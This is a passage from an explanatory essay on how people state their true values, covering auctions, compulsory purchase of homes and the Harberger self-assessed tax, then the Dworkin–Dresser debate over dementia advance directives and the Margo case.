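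People don't always see this. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that bidders in laboratory auctions of this kind tended to offer more than the item was worth to them. Even an honest bid may be a poor guess of the item's value to the bidder. If Ana has never heard the band, she might change her bid after seeing what its fans were bidding. The auction also favours richer bidders, just as adding up offers does.

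### Taking someone's home

Ana can stay out of an auction, but the government can often force a homeowner to sell a house that stands in the way of a new road, usually at close to the market price. Governments have this power partly because the last owner to sell could otherwise demand a very high price.

But many people value their homes above the market price, which is one reason they haven't sold them. Suppose a road would be worth £4 million, after construction costs, and needs ten houses with a market price of £300,000 each. If the owners value their houses at £420,000 on average, they lose £4.2 million, and the road does more harm than good. The council builds it anyway, because it pays only the market price of £3 million. It could ask the owners what their homes are worth to them, but they would have reason to exaggerate, and the council might then abandon a road worth building.

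Wilhelmina Dery was born in 1918 in a house in New London, Connecticut, and was still living there when the city decided to take it for a redevelopment. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 2005, in *Kelo v. City of New London*. The market price of such a house doesn't include what it is worth to someone who has lived in it for more than 80 years. Michigan now requires the government to pay at least 125% of market value when it takes someone's main home, but a fixed premium is too much for an owner who was about to move and may still be too little for someone like Dery.

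In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger suggested making property owners name their own price. They would pay tax on that price and would have to sell to anyone who offered it. An owner who named a low price to reduce her tax might therefore lose a house she wanted to keep. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl revived the idea in their book *Radical Markets* (2018).

These pressures lead owners to state their true values only if the tax rate is right. Suppose Ruth's house is worth £400,000 to her and the tax is 2% a year. Adding £1,000 to her stated price costs her £20 a year in tax. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone will buy at about that price, the extra £1,000 also earns her an average of £20 a year, so she has no reason to move away from £400,000. If the chance is 10%, it earns her £100, and she should overstate. If the chance is 0.5%, it earns her only £5, and she should understate.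 So she has to guess what buyers will do, which she wouldn't need to do in a second-price auction, and the government has to guess too when it sets the tax.

A more serious objection is that the tax makes people pay for being attached to their homes. If Sam, who earns £15,000 a year, also wouldn't sell his house for less than £400,000, he must pay £8,000 a year to keep it, over half his income. Ruth, who earns four times as much, could afford the same tax much more easily. And an owner who wouldn't sell at any price can't honestly write down a figure, like the villagers who refused to put a price on a child's life.

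### Instructions for later

Patients who write an advance directive while they can still decide should spare their relatives some guessing. But if a patient writes only that they refuse "heroic measures," a doctor still won't know whether to treat pneumonia with antibiotics. People also write directives about conditions they have never experienced. In *Advance Care Planning*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that there should be limits on what directives can do, partly because people are bad at predicting what life with dementia would be like.

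In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) accepts that people predict such things badly, but he thinks a competent person should still be able to decide in advance how others will treat her if she loses the capacity to live by her values. A directive about dementia would carry little weight if we respected people's choices only because they know their own interests best. But we let people smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't, so Dworkin thinks we have another reason to respect their choices. He argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives, including how they end, by their own values.

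Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he changes his mind while competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. But if he demands a transfusion while temporarily deranged by an accident, and would be appalled when he recovered, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, but Dworkin argues that he was capable of revoking his earlier decision only in the first.

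Dworkin concludes that if someone refuses life-saving treatment while competent, then later develops severe dementia and pleads for it, his autonomy gives him no right to it. Dworkin admits that we may be unable to turn such a person away, but says that treating him would violate his autonomy. A daughter's prediction of what her father would have chosen may help to show what is good for him, but only a decision he actually made has the authority that comes from autonomy.

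### Margo

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with dementia whom a medical student called "one of the happiest people I have known". She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches and reading mystery novels, though she kept losing her place in the books. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had refused all life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. He thinks doctors should follow that instruction, even though she is happy. He argues that following it would also be better for her, because people have *critical interests* in living the kind of life they consider good, as well as interests in pleasant experiences.

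Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society has moral and legal duties to protect people with disabilities, including dementia. In her view, the younger Margo's contempt for life with dementia gives her no more right than anyone else to endanger the older Margo.

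In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer have critical interests or any capacity for autonomy. A woman who has forgotten her career might still insist on helping to lay the table because she thinks she ought to be useful. That looks like a value, not just a wish for a pleasant afternoon. Jaworska's argument helps Margo only if Margo still values something in this way, while Dresser's can protect her even if she can now only enjoy things.

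Dworkin's example of the Witness also differs from Margo's case, because the deranged man will recover and again hold the values his doctors are protecting, while Margo won't. Dworkin can reply that a promise to a dying friend still binds us after her death, but keeping such a promise doesn't usually require letting a contented person die.

He also assumes that the younger and older Margo are the same person, and accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if they weren't. If dementia has left a new person in Margo's place, the directive is one person's judgement of what another person's life is worth.

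Even if the woman who refused treatment and the patient with dementia are the same person, her reason for refusing matters. If she expected dementia to make her miserable, her happiness shows that she was mistaken, as healthy people often are about illness, and her doctors have a strong reason to treat her. But in the version in Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (2018), she considered self-awareness essential to a worthwhile life. Her present happiness doesn't refute that, so a doctor who treats her must decide that her enjoyment outweighs her earlier values. That seems right if she needs only a course of antibiotics, since she would gain years she enjoys and can no longer be troubled by the thought of living them. It is much less clear if the treatment would frighten or hurt her every week.

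A directive form could include a section where the person explains her reasons and says whether the directive should apply even if she later seems happy. Her answer wouldn't settle how much authority she has over her later self, but her doctors would know whether she had foreseen that she might be happy.
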